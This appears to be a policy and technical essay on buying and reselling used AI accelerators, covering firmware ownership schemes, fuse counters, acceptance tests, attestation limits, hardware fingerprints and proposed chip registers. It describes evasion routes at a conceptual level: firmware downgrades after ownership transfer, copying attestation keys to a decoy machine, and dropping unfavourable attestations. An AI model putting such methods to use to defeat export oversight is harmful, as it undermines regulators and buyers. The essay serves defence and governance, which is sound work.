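A chip can refuse outdated firmware by enforcing a minimum version. Hillier and Zhang treat this minimum as the owner's setting and reset it to the vendor's baseline when ownership changes. Each owner can then choose an update policy, and the vendor's repair department receives chips in a uniform state. Without the reset, a buyer whose software needs firmware version 6 could not use a chip whose seller had set the minimum at 9.

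The reset also makes old flaws exploitable again. Suppose the vendor's baseline is version 3, version 9 fixed a serious flaw, and the seller raised the minimum to 9. After the transfer, the chip accepts versions 3 to 8, which all have valid vendor signatures. Someone who handles the chip before it reaches the buyer could install version 5 and exploit the flaw.

The buyer can close this gap quickly, because the command that installs a signing key also sets a new minimum version. The buyer should set the minimum to the newest safe version, load that version and then request an attestation. With Caliptra, firmware version 5 can't sign an attestation with version 9's key. A buyer who postpones these steps until the accelerator is running jobs accepts the risk until then. With OpenTitan, the new owner's configuration can set a minimum for the owner's firmware or keep the existing one, so the protection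 doesn't have to lapse at each sale.

### What a fuse count of 5 can mean

Of these designs, only Caliptra's fuses permanently mark the chip for some changes of owner. According to CHIPS Alliance, locking, disabling or unlocking a chip burns one bit, as does overriding its lock. Volatile ownership burns none. An owner can also rotate (replace) the signing key without unlocking the chip, perhaps because an employee has leaked the old one. CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* describes a rotation command that burns two bits, so the number of burned bits stays odd and the chip stays locked.

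Suppose a buyer learns that a used accelerator has a count of 5. The number is odd, so the chip is locked or disabled, and several histories fit:

| History | Count after each step | Owners who locked the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Three owners in succession | Lock 1, unlock 2, lock 3, unlock 4, lock 5 | 3 |
| One owner who rotated keys twice | Lock 1, rotate 3, rotate 5 | 1 |
| One owner who rotated keys once, then a repair and a new owner | Lock 1, rotate 3, vendor override 4, lock 5 | 2 |

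The count can go from 1 to 3, and from 3 to 5, either by a rotation or by an unlock and a new lock. In general, for an odd count *n*,

$$1 \ \le\ \text{owners who locked the chip}\ \le\ \frac{n+1}{2}$$

For *n* = 5, the upper limit is 3. The true number can be lower even without a rotation, because one owner may unlock a chip and lock it again. The formula also doesn't count volatile owners, so a chip with a count of 5 could have had 50 of them.

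The counter ties the ownership record to the chip and prevents anyone from restoring an old record. Reading the counter as a history is an inference, since CHIPS Alliance doesn't give that as a purpose. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* marks the array as for the microcontroller's internal use only, so a buyer may have no supported way to read it. Hillier and Zhang don't include the count in the ownership details they want in attestations either, though a chip maker could add it.

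Each change of state uses one bit, so the array's 256 bits allow 128 cycles of locking and unlocking. A planning example from CHIPS Alliance lists 256 changes of state for a 128-bit array, which can support only 128. The example was probably meant for the 256-bit array.

Two readings of the count are much more informative than one. If the count is 6 when the seller unlocks an accelerator and still 6 when it arrives, nobody locked it on the way. If the count has risen to 8, somebody locked and then released it, because a chip with an even count has to be locked before anything else can burn a fuse. A seller who writes the count on the delivery note therefore gives the buyer a fairly good way to check whether anyone took ownership of the chip in transit, although this check would miss someone who used it only under volatile ownership.

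### Lost keys and repair returns

An owner who loses the private lock key can't unlock the chip, but under the OCP design the vendor can. The chip issues a random challenge, the vendor signs it, and once the chip verifies the signature as the vendor's, it becomes unclaimed, with no need for the owner's consent. Hillier and Zhang wanted this because owners often return faulty devices with their keys still installed, and because the owner's mistake may have made the device unusable.

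If the sealed record in Caliptra's flash memory is damaged but the keys are safe, the server's management controller can restore the record from a backup. This burns no fuse and leaves the ownership unchanged. The backup must match the current count, so one made before the last key rotation won't work. CHIPS Alliance warns that losing power partway through a rotation can leave a chip unable to start until somebody recovers it.

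The vendor, or anyone who obtained its private key, could use the override to remove the owner's keys from any chip within reach. Vendors may therefore let an owner disable the override when installing the lock key, but if that owner later loses the lock key, the chip stays locked for good. Caliptra chips can also leave the factory without a recovery key for the vendor, which CHIPS Alliance says permanently disables the override. A buyer should ask whether the override is disabled before paying for locked accelerators.

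Insolvency makes the problem more likely, because an administrator may sell the racks after the employees with access to the lock key have left. The buyer then has to apply to the vendor for an override, and the vendor can decide what proof of ownership to require. The override erases the former owner's keys, but if the vendor keeps a file on each application, an investigator could learn from it who had the chip on the date of the application.

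Repair returns make the chain of custody harder to trace. If a faulty GPU used the OCP design, an override by the vendor's repair department would remove the keys of the company that returned it. The next customer would receive an unclaimed chip, and if it used Caliptra, its fuse count would be one higher. Only the vendor's repair records would connect the two customers.

A FIDO voucher can lose its record of a customer who returns a device. To return it, the customer adds an entry to the voucher that signs the device over to the retailer. The FIDO Alliance lets the retailer then cut the voucher back to where the retailer's key first appears. This deletes both the sale and the return, so the voucher looks as if the retailer never sold the device. If the customer has lost its key and can't sign the device back, someone has to reset the device and repeat the factory procedure, which creates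 a new voucher.

OpenTitan has no comparable override for an ordinary lost key. An owner who has lost the unlock key but still has the owner key can install a new unlock key if the chip's settings allow signed updates without unlocking. Under the most permissive setting for resale, even changing keys requires the unlock key first. A chip can also enter a recovery state, in which it has no owner and can't accept one. Only the company that set up that model of chip can then repair it.

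### Interception in transit

Unclaimed accelerators are most vulnerable in a truck or a customs warehouse, where a thief who opens the crate can install keys and lock the chips. The buyer then can't load any firmware and needs the vendor's help. This is expensive, but the buyer will notice the attack.

An attacker who wants to avoid notice could install altered firmware and hope the buyer uses the accelerator without claiming it first. If the chip also requires the vendor's signature, the attacker can install only firmware that the vendor has signed. After a reset of the minimum version, however, this includes old releases with known flaws. The OCP design covers attacks through software commands but not attacks on the hardware itself, so a chip that passes every check might still have been physically probed.

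When the chip arrives, the buyer should read its ownership state before doing anything else. If the seller described the chip as unclaimed but it is locked, someone else has certainly had possession of it. But an attacker who locked the chip and then unlocked it would leave only a higher fuse count, and one who used it under volatile ownership would leave no trace in the ownership records.

The seller can avoid much of this risk by shipping the accelerators locked. Hillier and Zhang recommend locking for server makers who send equipment through hostile places, and the same approach would work for a resale. On delivery, the buyer reads a challenge from each chip and sends it to the seller, who returns a signature that unlocks the chip. A thief can't replace the signing key but could still run the accelerator with the seller's firmware. Locking brings back some of the coordination that the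 OCP design was meant to remove, but only for parties who choose it. It also gives the seller an occasion to make a dated record of which chip it released and who asked for it.

Even in a running server, a malicious cloud tenant or an attacker who has taken over the management controller could claim an accelerator that its owner never claimed. An owner who doesn't want to sign firmware can prevent this by putting the chip in the disabled state. Hillier and Zhang generally advise this only where the vendor has signed all the firmware and settings, because no owner's signature protects them in that state.

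### Processors locked to one server maker

AMD's Platform Secure Boot can permanently restrict which servers a resold processor works in. When a server maker enables the feature, the processor permanently stores a hash of the maker's firmware-signing key in its fuses. From then on, the processor starts only with firmware that the maker has signed, so it won't start on another maker's motherboard. This protects the server against tampered firmware, but AMD provides no way for a later owner to remove the restriction.

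Platform Secure Boot applies to server processors, but it affects sales of accelerators because they usually come in complete servers. The A100 cluster, for example, included AMD server processors. If the server maker used Platform Secure Boot, a broker who broke up the racks could sell the A100s to anyone, but could sell the processors only to people with that maker's boards. A buyer can find out whether a processor is locked to one maker's boards by asking the maker or by trying it on another company's board.

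In its article on resale, CHIPS Alliance criticises permanently fused signing keys because they force owners to choose between security and reuse. The criticism is fair, although fused keys make tracing slightly easier by giving owners a reason to sell a server whole. A whole server has simpler records than one whose GPUs and processors went to different buyers. This small benefit hardly justifies scrapping working processors, and a chip can enforce an owner's signature by fusing a counter instead of the key, as Caliptra does.

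### A tenant with the signing key and a landlord with the lock

A cloud tenant may want to control which firmware runs on a rented accelerator. The OCP design can allow this without letting the tenant keep control of the machine, because it has two keys. The tenant owns the signing key, and the landlord (the owner or operator) keeps the lock key. When the lease ends, the landlord uses the lock key to install the next tenant's signing key.

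Hillier and Zhang say that this use is still under discussion and would require the vendor to also sign the firmware that handles ownership commands. Otherwise a tenant could sign a version that ignores the landlord's commands, and the landlord's key would be useless. The landlord and tenant would also have to agree, through a signing service, on which firmware the tenant's key may sign. If the landlord needs some firmware that only the landlord signs, the chip would need a third layer of signatures, which the current version doesn't cover.

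The same arrangement could suit a finance firm that leases out accelerators. By holding the lock key, the firm could prevent the lessee from transferring control to a buyer. If the lessee defaulted, the firm could also replace the lessee's signing key, provided it had access to the machine. It would have to find the machine first, because the lock key doesn't reveal a chip's location.

For short rentals, the landlord can use volatile ownership instead. The landlord controls a separate security chip in the server, which gives the accelerator the tenant's signing key each time the accelerator powers up. The landlord takes back control of the accelerator by cutting its power.

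Cloud companies that change tenants often have a strong reason to prefer volatile ownership, because key rotation uses up fuses. In Caliptra, the first lock burns one of the 256 fuse bits and each change of tenant by key rotation burns two, so the chip has room for 127 changes. At one tenant a week, the bits would run out in less than two and a half years. Volatile ownership has no such limit, but it leaves no mark on the fuses, so the chip carries no evidence that it ever had a different tenant.

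## Deciding whether to trust a used accelerator

A buyer who has replaced the seller's keys controls the accelerator, but may still hesitate to put anything valuable on it. An earlier holder could have swapped a part, worn out the memory or copied a secret from the chip without causing the ownership transfer to fail.

Buyers and regulators need to trust a used accelerator for different reasons. The buyer wants to know whether the chip is safe for private work, such as training a model on hospital records. A regulator wants to know whether it can rely on the chip's reports, for example that a particular H100 is still in Johor and runs approved firmware. The buyer keeps the chip in its own building and worries about what earlier holders did to it. The regulator also has to worry about the buyer, who can keep the chip in a locked room for years with as many engineers as it likes. A chip can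 therefore be safe enough for the buyer even if its reports are of little use to the regulator.

### Seven acceptance tests

The buyer should run these tests in order, in its own servers, on a network with no connection to its other machines:

| Test | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the delivery to the inventory | Missing, extra or exchanged parts | Parts with false labels |
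| 2. Challenge each device | Counterfeits and relabelled chips | A genuine chip whose key somebody has copied |
| 3. Check the certificate chain and its revocation | Keys that the maker never certified or has since revoked | Stolen keys that nobody has reported |
| 4. Reinstall the firmware | Parts that refuse the maker's firmware; it also removes most altered firmware | Altered hardware, and small parts the buyer overlooks |
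| 5. Restart and repeat the attestation | An update that failed, or debugging left on | Earlier firmware and most physical tampering |
| 6. Test performance and wear | Failing memory, bad links, poor cooling, a slow chip sold as a faster model | Hours of use, and faults that appear only occasionally |
| 7. Inspect the boards | Added components, fresh solder, replaced parts | Changes inside the chip |

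An A100 has no supported attestation, so its buyer can't run the second, third or fifth test.

The buyer first compares the seller's inventory with the labels and with the serial numbers that the buyer's software reads from the boards. A mismatch may only mean that a technician replaced a GPU. Boxes and labels are weak evidence of what is inside. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the accused showed inspectors dummy servers in the company's packaging, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

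The buyer needs to run the second test on its own server because, according to Intel's documentation, a GPU's evidence comes from the Nvidia driver on the machine that houses it. If the seller ran the test on its own server, it could forward the challenge to a different, genuine H100 and show the buyer that result. The buyer should also request and save a full attestation before replacing the firmware.

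The revocation check in the third test works only if somebody has told Nvidia that a key is unsafe. The buyer should ask Nvidia as well as the seller to explain any revoked certificate.

The buyer should download firmware from the manufacturers and reinstall it on the GPUs, the management controller, the network cards and the NVSwitch chips. The installed firmware often performs the update itself, so an altered version could report a successful update without making one. Repeating the attestation after a full restart would expose this on an H100. On an A100, the buyer has to rely on the update tool's report.

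A good chip can also fail attestation. The Trusted Computing Group warns in its article on attestation and AI that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. The risk is probably higher for used chips, because more of them have been repaired. An H100 may fail only because it has had a memory repair that Nvidia's older drivers reject, so the buyer should update the driver and retry attestation before blaming the seller.

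For the sixth test, the buyer runs every GPU at full load for at least a day, watches the temperatures and compares each GPU's speed with its neighbours'. The buyer should also compare the lifetime error counts with those the seller saved before erasing the machines. If a count has gone down, somebody cleared it or swapped the board.

Board inspection comes last because it is slow and requires taking the servers apart. The inspector compares each board with photographs of a known-good one. Most buyers can inspect only a sample.

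### Firmware the chip ran last year

Suppose a seller ran an H100 with seriously flawed firmware throughout 2025, then installed the approved version in November 2026. When the chip next starts, its root of trust discards the old hashes and measures only the firmware it is loading now. The buyer therefore receives the same measurements that a chip that had always run the approved version would produce.

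*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the hardware prevents anyone from changing loaded firmware until the next reset. An attestation is therefore good evidence about the firmware from the chip's last start until its next one. To cover a whole year, an operator would have to save an attestation after every start and show that there were no other starts. Nvidia's attestation claims don't appear to include a count of restarts, so a dishonest operator could, for example, save 200 favorable attestations and leave out 10 unfavorable ones.

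### An earlier holder with physical access

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) reports that researchers have extracted attestation keys from some commercial server processors, though none of these were GPUs. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) argue that someone with physical access and the right laboratory equipment might be able to extract an Nvidia GPU's keys too, but they don't report a case of this.

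Whoever copies a chip's key can sign reports in that chip's name from another machine, while the original chip continues to pass every test. Bayes' rule shows why passing gives the buyer no reassurance about this fault:

$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{no fault}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{fault})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{no fault})}$$

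The last fraction is the rate at which faulty chips pass divided by the rate at which sound chips pass. For a counterfeit without a valid key it is almost zero, so passing nearly rules out a counterfeit. For a chip with a copied key it is 1, so a buyer who believed that one H100 in 1,000 had a copied key should still believe that after all 1,000 have passed. Installing new firmware and owner keys doesn't help either, because the secret in the fuses stays the same.

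AMD and Intel don't promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. In October 2025, AMD (2025) responded to such research by saying it planned no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines. Intel (2025) said the findings didn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

Nvidia promises a little more protection. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, its confidential computing covers software attacks, attempts to restore old software and "basic physical attacks", but not sophisticated physical attacks. An H100 can run confidential work only alongside an AMD or Intel processor, so the buyer of a complete server is also exposed to whatever AMD and Intel exclude. The white paper's claim that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect any meaningful modification during shipping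 is too strong, since sophisticated physical attacks are excluded.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud tenant, who fears the host's software, because the data centre's guards and locked doors deal with most intruders. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that this position assumes a trustworthy data centre without saying so. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that an attestation looks the same whether the server is in a large cloud company's data centre or a garage, and a used server may have been in both.

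A copied key is more dangerous if the buyer rents the chip to remote customers than if the buyer works directly on it in its own rack. Remote customers rely on attestation to check that they have reached the right machine. A buyer working directly on the chip already knows which machine it is using, and a thief elsewhere can't read that work merely by impersonating the chip.

An operator could defeat the regulator's check by copying an H100's key to a cheaper machine, leaving that machine in its place, and moving the H100 abroad. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to audit secret AI work, recommends that nobody with an incentive to cheat have physical access to the machine that produces the evidence, and suggests using a neutral host, such as a cloud company. That works for an auditor's own server, but a regulator can't move every accelerator in Malaysia to a neutral host.

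Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards do for nuclear material, but needn't make it impossible. He also distinguishes commercial companies from non-state groups and states. Tamper evidence is a sensible standard for a company that could lose its supply of new chips if an inspector found a broken seal. A state with its own chip laboratories would be harder to deter and could probably hide the damage better.

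### Laboratory inspection and sealed enclosures

Laboratory inspection is the main technical way to look for tampering that has already happened. A laboratory can X-ray a board and compare it with a known good one, which reveals more than a visual inspection. To examine the circuits inside the chip, it usually has to open the package, which may destroy the chip. The buyer can therefore submit only a few chips from a large lot, and a clean result for those is weak evidence that none of the others were altered. A thief may also have copied a key without leaving any mark. Under the January export rule, American laboratories already have to test the performance of chips bound for China, and BIS could ask them to check for tampering too.

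An enclosure fitted before a custody gap can protect a chip during the gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a case with a second processor that monitors the chip. If anyone tried to open the case, a separate mechanism would wipe the secrets inside, including the key that signs reports. The mechanism could also burn fuses to disable the chip permanently.

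How drastically an accelerator's enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what the regulator wants. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that tamper evidence is enough to verify what operators did, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Guarantees about future use also require the enclosure to disable the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the controls.

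For resale, wiping a chip's signing key when its case is breached is probably better than permanently disabling the chip. A buyer would see that the chip could no longer sign, and could still use it for work that doesn't need attestation. If a breach disabled the chips permanently, an accident such as a dropped crate could destroy millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Repairs would need an authorised workshop to open the case, install a new key and record the reason.

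These enclosures are still proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that adapting existing enclosures could take substantial work, partly because AI chips produce far more heat than most computer hardware. The case has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The paper also mentions mounting components so that removing them leaves a visible trace, which might be easier to add to ordinary boards. For now, buyers and sellers can at least put numbered seals on the crates, which protect the chips in transit but not before they are packed.

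### Hardware fingerprints

No two chips leave the factory exactly alike. A hardware fingerprint is a measurement of these small differences that is distinctive enough to identify one device and stable enough to repeat. *CPU-Auth* (2026) notes that fingerprints are less secure than a dedicated security component, but cheaper and easier to use at scale. They are useful after a custody gap because a thief who copies a device's key does not also copy its fingerprint.

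Tee and Happel tested the idea on Nvidia's H200. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. That order differs slightly from chip to chip. A random seed determines which threads compete and how long each waits, so a cheat can't reuse an old answer.

They ran the program on 24 H200s that they rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, or 480 runs in total. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered fingerprints and used the other two as tests. The program measured the distance between fingerprints *f* and *g* as

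$$D(f,g)=\sum_i |f_i-g_i|$$

and attributed each test run to the GPU with the closest registered fingerprint.

| Method | Correct | 95% confidence interval | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% | 1.2% |
| Better match of two test runs | 100% | 98.5–100% | 0% |

This is a good result for a method that needs no new hardware, but the sample is small. Even the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, which would mean 144 mistakes in a stock of 9,600. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip as the number of chips grows. The test was also easier than a real inspection, because the program only had to match each GPU to one of 24 registered ones, while an inspector has to recognize an unregistered decoy. For that, the inspector needs a maximum allowed distance between fingerprints, and error rates for that limit.

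Two other studies suggest that GPUs differ in measurable ways. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two L40 cards whose average cache delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. The pattern of delays across each chip still separated them with 100% accuracy, though two cards are too few to estimate an error rate. The difference may be partly because Nvidia disables two of the L40's 144 processing units, and which two can differ between cards. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a similar fingerprint stayed stable under heavy load on two Blackwell GPUs, but these were different products and so easier to tell apart.

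Fingerprints may not survive a resale. Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that theirs stay stable after transport, a power cut or a GPU's working life, and a used chip has been through all of these. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) cites earlier studies of hardware fingerprints in which temperature, voltage and ageing flipped about 1 to 5% of the bits. The work concerns FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, so the figure may not hold for GPUs. Designers can select the more stable bits or use longer fingerprints, and a register could replace each chip's fingerprint every year so that the chip never had to match a very old one.

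Someone must also take the first fingerprint before the gap. A buyer who fingerprints an H100 on arrival can recognise it in 2029 but learns nothing about its history in 2025. In a sale, the most promising use is for the seller to run the program before packing the chips and the buyer to repeat it on delivery. If the method proved stable enough, this would detect a chip substituted in transit, even one with a copied key. The method needs no special hardware, so engineers might also be able to adapt it to the A100, which has no identity that a buyer can check cryptographically.

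### Operators' statements of possession

A data centre operator can sign a statement that a particular device is in its building. Google already provides something close to this for some cloud servers. According to Flashbots' announcement of Google's provenance checks, the attestation of a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX includes an identifier for the host computer. Anyone can look it up in Google's public registry to see whether the host belongs to Google.

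*Proof of Cloud* proposes tying an attestation to a specific physical machine in a known data centre, and has a prototype on Google's cloud. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the principle as combining two roots of trust, one from the chip manufacturer and the other from the data centre operator. A thief with only the manufacturer's key would fail the operator's check. Intel has announced Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner vouches for a machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations issue endorsements that would work with processors from several makers.

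Google's check identifies the host processor, not the GPUs. A technician could move eight H100s from a registered server to an unregistered one, and the registry entry would stay the same. The operator would need to list the GPUs' own identity keys and update the list after repairs. It would also have to take each server off the registry when it sells it. Otherwise, a used server in a buyer's basement would still appear to be in a professionally guarded data centre.

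These statements help the buyer more than the regulator, because the operator that signs them may be the company the regulator suspects. They would be more useful for resale if operators also signed one when a device left, giving its identity and its arrival and departure dates. The next owner could keep it as evidence of custody. Its accuracy would depend on the operator's honesty, but if it were false, an investigator could question whoever signed it.

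### H100s bought directly from their operator

A hospital group buys eight servers with a total of 64 H100s from the cloud company that bought them new in 2023. Before shutting them down, the cloud company saves an attestation, the identity certificate and the error counts for every GPU. It packs the servers in crates with numbered seals and sends the seal numbers separately.

On delivery, the hospital checks the seals and runs all seven tests. The 64 device identities and the error counts match the seller's list. One GPU fails its first attestation because of an old memory repair, but passes after a driver update. The hospital reinstalls the firmware, repeats the attestations and finds nothing unusual on the boards.

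The hospital can run private work on these machines in its own building. If it also wants to rent them to outside researchers as confidential servers, it has to explain that data travels unencrypted between the GPUs when all eight Hopper GPUs are assigned to one virtual machine, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The outside researchers would therefore have to trust the hospital's staff and the security of its building. Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links.

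A regulator can rely on the sale records to establish which chips moved, who sold them to whom, and what firmware they had on both dates. It can't give the same weight to a report that the chips sign in 2028, because the hospital will have had physical access to them for about two years by then. To trust that report as much, the regulator would need inspections, or enclosures that the hospital couldn't open unnoticed.

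The main remaining doubt is whether the cloud company's own staff tampered with the chips. The staff had the chips for three years and knew from the negotiations who would get them, and the seals only cover the journey. Still, the seller is a known company that the hospital can sue, and the hospital has about as much evidence as a buyer of used accelerators can get today.

### The A100 cluster bought from a broker

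An A100 cluster listed on eBay would be hard to check. It has 1,200 compute nodes that hold the GPUs and 900 administration machines, three in every rack, according to TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs*. The seller accepted no returns, so the buyer should test the hardware before paying.

The buyer can match serial numbers, reinstall firmware, test performance and inspect a sample of boards. Soha also advises a buyer of this lot to check the connections between racks and the management software. Running each node under load for one day, 40 at a time, would take 30 days and need up to 260 kilowatts, at 6.5 kilowatts per node. The administrative machines need particular care because they can control the others. Replacing all 900 might be cheaper than investigating them.

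If the tests go well, the buyer can use the A100s for its own ordinary work in its own building, on a network that blocks unexpected outgoing connections. It shouldn't offer them to outside customers as confidential machines or use them for model weights that a well-funded rival would want to steal. Whoever held the A100s in 2022 couldn't have known who would buy them in 2026, so a targeted attack from that period is unlikely. The broker and the carriers are better placed to target the buyer.

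The regulator can count the A100s and read their labels, but shouldn't treat any data they return as independent evidence. It also can't tell from the hardware where the A100s were before the sale, or whether the firmware updates worked.

The most useful addition would be a signed list from the unnamed hyperscaler with all 9,600 serial numbers and their dates of service. The company could leave out its customers and site addresses. The list would take very little work to prepare if the company's inventory is in order, and it would narrow the custody gap to the period since the racks left the company's data centres. A buyer would still have to trust that the A100s with those serial numbers on their labels were the ones on the list.

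### A mixed lot of unknown origin

Suppose a dealer offers 200 loose modules, 120 labelled H100 and 80 labelled A100, with no invoices or earlier owners' names. The first problem is legal, since a buyer who ignores signs of an export violation may commit one too. The buyer should ask for the missing papers and get legal advice before testing anything, and should not buy if the dealer refuses to explain where the modules came from.

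If the purchase can go ahead, the buyer needs a suitable server to test the H100s, which can be done in 15 batches of eight. Suppose 112 pass attestation immediately, 5 more pass after a driver update, and 3 never produce a valid signature. Those 3 may be counterfeit or just broken, but the buyer should reject them either way. The A100s get only the performance, memory and board tests, which would expose a slower chip with a false label but not a genuine A100 with another card's serial number.

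The 117 good H100s are genuine and in an approved state, but their history is unknown. The buyer can use them, and any A100s that work well, for jobs that would do no harm if they leaked, such as training on public data. Private work would be risky, because an unknown holder may have had physical access to the chips for years, and inspecting enough modules in a laboratory could cost more than the buyer saved by buying used.

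Both the H100s and the A100s lack a history, but the H100s are more useful to a regulator. Their identity keys provide a reliable starting point for new records, and the regulator can ask Nvidia who first received those chips. If Nvidia's files showed that 40 of them went to a data centre in Johor whose operator still claims to have them, the buyer would probably be holding diverted chips and would have to stop using or reselling them and call a lawyer. The 80 A100s might come from the same data centre, but the buyer would have only their serial numbers as evidence.

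## Recording the transfer in a register

No government appears to run a register of individual accelerators, so the buyer of those 80 loose A100s has nowhere to look up their serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that they knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing AI chips, and no government seems to have announced any since.

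Officials collect some related information, such as BIS's monthly reports, but apparently not serial numbers. In June 2025, researchers urged BIS to require notification of advanced chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). An export notice wouldn't reveal a later sale inside the destination country.

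Under the Chip Security Act, chipmakers would track their processors and notify the government if they suspected that prohibited users had them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026), so officials would hear mainly about suspicious cases. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants every exported chip tagged with its destination country, according to Eastland, but a country can contain hundreds of possible holders. The inspectors who carried out the bill's periodic inventories would also need a list of the chips they should find.

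### Reports from sellers and reports from holders

Proposals for a register differ mainly over who has to report. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chip producers, sellers and resellers could report each transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diversion and assign liability. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a minimal register could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Scher and Thiergart would instead require owners or data centre operators to register the chips they have and update the entry after a sale.

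*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes two databases, one for what manufacturers make and sell and another for each chip's later movements. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes an American register that BIS would run. An international non-profit could also run a register.

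| Proposal | What the register contains | Who could read it | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Transfers of new, cutting-edge chips | Policymakers and auditors | Whoever an audit finds responsible |
| Belfield | Transfers and owners, from the factory to destruction | The United States and its allies | The latest holder in the chain |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Serial numbers, owners, transfers, locations and declared purposes | An international body and national regulators | Violators, who could lose their chips and their suppliers |
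| Scher and Thiergart | Chips, owners and locations | A central regulator | Left open, because the paper is about detection |
| Convergence Analysis | Chips and transfers | BIS | Companies that don't report, which could lose American supplies |
| A non-profit register | Owners, large rentals and destroyed chips | Possibly everyone | The holder, who could lose a deposit |

The six companies Belfield identifies could supply good records of where chips originate, especially since Sastry and colleagues consider it very hard to build a secret factory for advanced chips. But a broker could sell A100s to a start-up without any of the six hearing about it.

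A register that relies on holders to report their chips covers a sale to a start-up if the start-up reports it. A smuggler wouldn't report a purchase, and without a notice from the seller, nobody would know that a report was missing. A register for used accelerators therefore needs reports from both the seller and the buyer. It also has to keep tracking chips that are no longer cutting-edge but remain under export control.

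Scher and Thiergart estimate that a government could set up an ownership and location register in under a year. They have low confidence in this estimate, which assumes political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The software would probably be easy to build, but getting thousands of companies to report accurately would take longer.

### The fields and states of an entry

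A workable entry needs seven fields. Here is one for an H100 that a finance firm has leased to a cloud company:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Device identity | Model, serial number and a hash of the certificate for the device identity key |
| Owner | The finance firm, with its company registration number |
| Operator | The cloud company, with its registration number |
| Site | Hall 2 of a data centre in Ohio |
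| Status | In service |
| Date | Since 8 March 2027 |
| Evidence | Signed delivery note, and the chip's reply to a random number |

For an A100, the identity field may contain only the model and serial number, and the evidence field should make this clear.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would add each chip's declared purpose to the register. This entry would be hard to keep current, because a cloud company can give the same chip a new purpose every hour. The register will at least identify the operator, and a regulator that needs to check a training run can ask the operator for its billing records.

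A new entry should never overwrite the previous one. If the clerk replaces the old owner's name with the new one, the register shows who has the chip today but no longer contains its chain of custody. Each correction should also be a separate entry, with the date and the name of the person who made it.

The status determines who has to answer for the chip:

| Status | Who answers for it | What ends this status |
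|---|---|---|
| In service | The operator | A notice of transfer, repair or storage |
| In storage | The owner, or the lessee if there is one | A notice that somebody has put it to work or sold it |
| In transit | The sender | The recipient's confirmation |
| In repair | The repairer | The chip's return, or its transfer to another customer |
| Missing | The last confirmed holder | A check of the chip's identity after somebody finds it |
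| Scrapped | Nobody | Nothing; if the chip reappears, the regulator investigates |

### Notice, transit, confirmation and closure

Suppose a company in Texas sells 64 H100s to a company in Ohio. The seller sends the register a notice with the identity of each chip, the buyer's name, the destination and the expected delivery date. For a sale abroad, it would add the export licence number. The register's software checks that the seller is the current holder of all 64 chips and that nobody has reported any of them missing. The buyer receives a copy of the notice and can object, for example if someone has used its name without permission.

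On 4 March the seller ships the H100s and adds the carrier's name and the seal numbers to the register. The status changes to "in transit", but the seller is still responsible for the chips.

The crates arrive on 8 March. The buyer installs the H100s, and the register checks each one's identity key against the entry. The buyer then confirms each chip whose key matches. This takes more work than signing for the whole delivery, but a buyer could sign for "64 GPUs" without noticing that one is a different GPU.

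The software then compares the buyer's list with the seller's. For every match, it closes the seller's entry, opens one for the buyer with the same date, and sends both companies a signed receipt. A chip that appears on only one list stays in the seller's name.

Some buyers can't perform the key check. A buyer of A100s would confirm their serial numbers instead. A broker without a suitable server could confirm the crates and their seal numbers, and leave the key check to the next buyer who installs the chips. Confirming only the crates is weaker evidence because nobody has looked inside them, but brokers would stop using the register if it refused that evidence.

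Buyers also have to confirm possession separately from accepting the goods. Testing whether 9,600 accelerators work properly may take a month, while reading their identities takes far less time. If one signature covered both, careful buyers would delay signing, and the register would list their chips as in transit for weeks after delivery.

### Why both parties have to confirm

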